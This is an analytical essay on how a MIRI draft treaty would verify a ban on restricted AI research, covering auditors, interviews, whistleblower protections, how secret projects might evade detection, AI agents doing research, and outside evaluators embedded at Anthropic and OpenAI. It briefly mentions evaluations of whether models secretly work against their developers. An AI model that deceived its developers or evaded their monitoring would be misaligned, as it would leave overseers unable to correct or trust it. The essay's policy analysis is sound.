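Article IX of the MIRI draft starts with national governments. Each would need an agency to keep in touch with scientists working close to Restricted Research, tell them where the limits are and penalise those who cross them. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting banned methods discovered by accident.

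The treaty's Research Controls division would then check on the governments. Scher and colleagues suggest that it interview people who used to do restricted work or now do something similar, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The United States and China would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. In the earlier draft, *Research Restriction Verification* from If Anyone Builds It, the treaty's own agency would do both, and inspectors would monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

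The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent for the auditors, since it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors know what a properly run reactor looks like. An auditor at a former AI company would have to tell whether an engineer who is speeding up a permitted product has also found a way to train a general model with less compute, and the engineer might not know that herself.

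Interviews have a different weakness. The researcher's own government may send an observer, who is meant to prevent misconduct but could also stop the researcher from saying anything useful. UN inspectors in Iraq had this problem shortly before the 2003 war, when scientists refused to talk to them without an Iraqi official present.

Article X adds protection for whistleblowers. Employers and governments could not retaliate against them or use confidentiality agreements to silence them, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum. A government could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories.

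The last check is on the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Inspectors would compare the methods in each run with an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. They could also ask questions if a model scored much better than approved methods normally do with that much computing. This is as close as the plan comes to an accounting balance. The check would not catch a government that used a new method only in a secret run.

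In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft of the treaty, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of checks as a "kitchen sink approach".

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about the number of people involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors listed for six major models plus an allowance for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that do not publish enough detail. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is thought to be critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model.

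The table shows how the interviewing workload grows with the size of the group, assuming that inspectors interview everyone twice a year and that one team can do 400 interviews a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Interview teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds (500 assumed here) | 3 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 |
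| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions (10 million assumed here) | 50,000 |

Two large governments could easily afford 25 teams and could probably manage 350. Which group they need to watch depends on the research they want to stop. Research that needs a large cluster happens mostly at the leading companies, so watching 5,000 people might be enough. But some research needs only a few chips, and many of the 70,000 conference attendees could do it. An alternative to deep learning might come from a mathematician who has never been to an AI conference. A treaty that lasts for decades would also have to cover people who are now at school.

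Watching a larger group also produces more false alarms. Suppose 50 people are secretly doing banned research, and inspectors flag 90 percent of them along with 2 percent of everyone else. In a group of 5,000, inspectors would flag 45 guilty people and 99 innocent ones. In a group of 70,000, they would flag the same 45 guilty people and about 1,400 innocent ones, and would have to investigate everyone they flagged.

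### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union built up an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban that took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

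Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large secret AI project. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that detection could take more than a decade. That programme did not face inspections like those in the MIRI draft, but inspections might not have exposed it. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, and their hosts still denied that there was an offensive programme. Much of the equipment could also have made vaccines, just as a cluster of AI chips can also run legal models.

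Governments had more success with weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many were suddenly poor, and Western officials feared that they would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center paid them to work on civilian projects, which also meant that its funders knew what they were working on. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment.

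It is a better precedent for paying scientists than for policing them, because the scientists applied for the money and could leave. Nobody knows how many would otherwise have worked for another country's weapons programme. AI researchers would also cost more. Paying 5,000 of them $500,000 a year to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, though that is a modest sum for two governments that believe they are preventing a catastrophe.

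### Large projects and small groups

Pasechnik's defection supports the emphasis on whistleblowers, who are much more useful against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a chance $p$ of exposing it in any year, the chance that somebody exposes a project of $n$ people within $t$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, a project of 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure in its first year. A group of five has a 5 percent chance in the first year and a 39 percent chance over a decade.

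In a closed country, $p$ could be far lower. If 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme for 14 years before its first senior defector, the rate was about one in 400,000 per person per year. At that rate, a project of 200 people could run for ten years with a 0.5 percent chance of exposure. One defector is a poor basis for a statistic, and AI researchers travel and change employers much more than Soviet biologists did. But a government that wanted to cheat could restrict their travel.

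A large project leaves other traces because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and well-known researchers, who have to leave their previous jobs. Scher worries that the United States and China would each hold back some chips before inspectors arrived and assign top scientists to use them. A treaty that stopped everyone from publishing would also remove one traditional clue. In 1942, Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb.

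A few theorists with ordinary computers leave almost none of these traces. This matters less while training a dangerous model takes a large cluster, because anyone using their idea still needs chips that inspectors can count. But if the idea made large clusters unnecessary, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on watching people.

### When AI systems do the research

Watching people also works less well if AI systems do the research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both companies made these assessments themselves, and Anthropic used its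 own models to make the ratings.

People still do much of OpenAI's research, so an inspector who interviewed its researchers would learn about most of its important projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update to its September post, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. These figures are also self-reported.

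That may not last, because the success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled since March. Scher said in his talk that counting researchers helps only as long as humans are the main concern. If agents let 20 people do the work of 200, the chance that somebody exposes the project in its first year falls from 87 percent to 18 percent, with $p$ still at 1 percent.

Agents need chips, however, which gives inspectors something else to look for. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and each of the top tenth used at least $23,000. The 16 H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep undeclared cost about $340 a day, with their $500,000 price spread over four years. The comparison is rough because list prices are higher than the cost of running a model, but a secret group that relied heavily on agents would probably want more chips than it could legally keep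 undeclared.

Monitoring computing would therefore become more important but also harder. Inspectors could prevent large training runs by insisting on slow connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Slow connections would not stop an agent from designing a better training method, since the agent is itself a finished model. Inspectors would have to know what users were asking the agent to do.

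Scher and colleagues note that AI companies already monitor for users who want help with biological weapons, though it is unclear how much they miss. Requests for help with AI research would be harder to detect because they look like ordinary programming. When the draft appeared in 2025, Scher and colleagues were somewhat reassured that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much, but that claim is harder to make now.

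### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access, though not to look for banned research. In September Amodei promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Later that month six companies pledged in the voluntary White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

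Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner within a week, but admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators should see. METR's team started in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

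OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and company | Terms | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
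| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well it monitors its models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | What happens inside models during training |

At Anthropic, these evaluators can see some research methods, but not the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. Evaluators also may not be free to publish the methods they see, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment show.

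OpenAI says its assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An expert could learn a lot about OpenAI's methods from these. But OpenAI can limit Apollo's access to protect its intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

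Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

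An evaluator can work within these limits when testing whether a model is deceptive, but could not be relied on to find banned research, because a company could put it in a project that the evaluator is not allowed to see. A treaty's auditors would need much wider access, and they would be harder to accept. Anthropic chose METR and can hold it to a contract, whereas under Article IX the auditor could be a Chinese official reading Anthropic's training code or an American official reading DeepSeek's.

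### What the checks would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. They want inspectors to keep secrets out of their reports where possible and to follow the intelligence agencies' rule that nobody passes on shared information without the supplier's permission. But Article X also requires the treaty's technical agency to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so the two countries with the most valuable methods would each see whatever inspectors found in the other.

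Advocates could point out that these secrets would be worth much less while the treaty barred everyone from training frontier models. But if the treaty collapsed, both countries would restart the race knowing more about each other's methods than they do now.

Researchers would lose some privacy even if they had always obeyed the law. Scher suggests that governments could learn from how they stop intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting. Those people accepted restrictions when they took their jobs, but a doctoral student who once worked on optimisers did not. The drafters answer that they want checks to be non-invasive and that only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Enforcing a ban that had to cover small experiments would mean monitoring tens of thousands of people rather than a few thousand.

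Whistleblowers would not be easy to protect either. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Article X would forbid retaliation, but someone would still have to decide whether an employee had reported a violation or leaked a secret.

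Safety research could suffer as well. A scientist who wants to know why a training method makes models deceptive has to study the method, which could put her on the list of people to interview. She might choose an easier subject. Scher and colleagues would let Controlled Research continue under monitoring, so the effect on her would depend largely on whether officials put her work in that class or banned it.

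An inspection agency would also compete with safety research for staff. An auditor who can recognise a better training method could probably do safety research instead, and a treaty that covered small experiments would need hundreds of such auditors.
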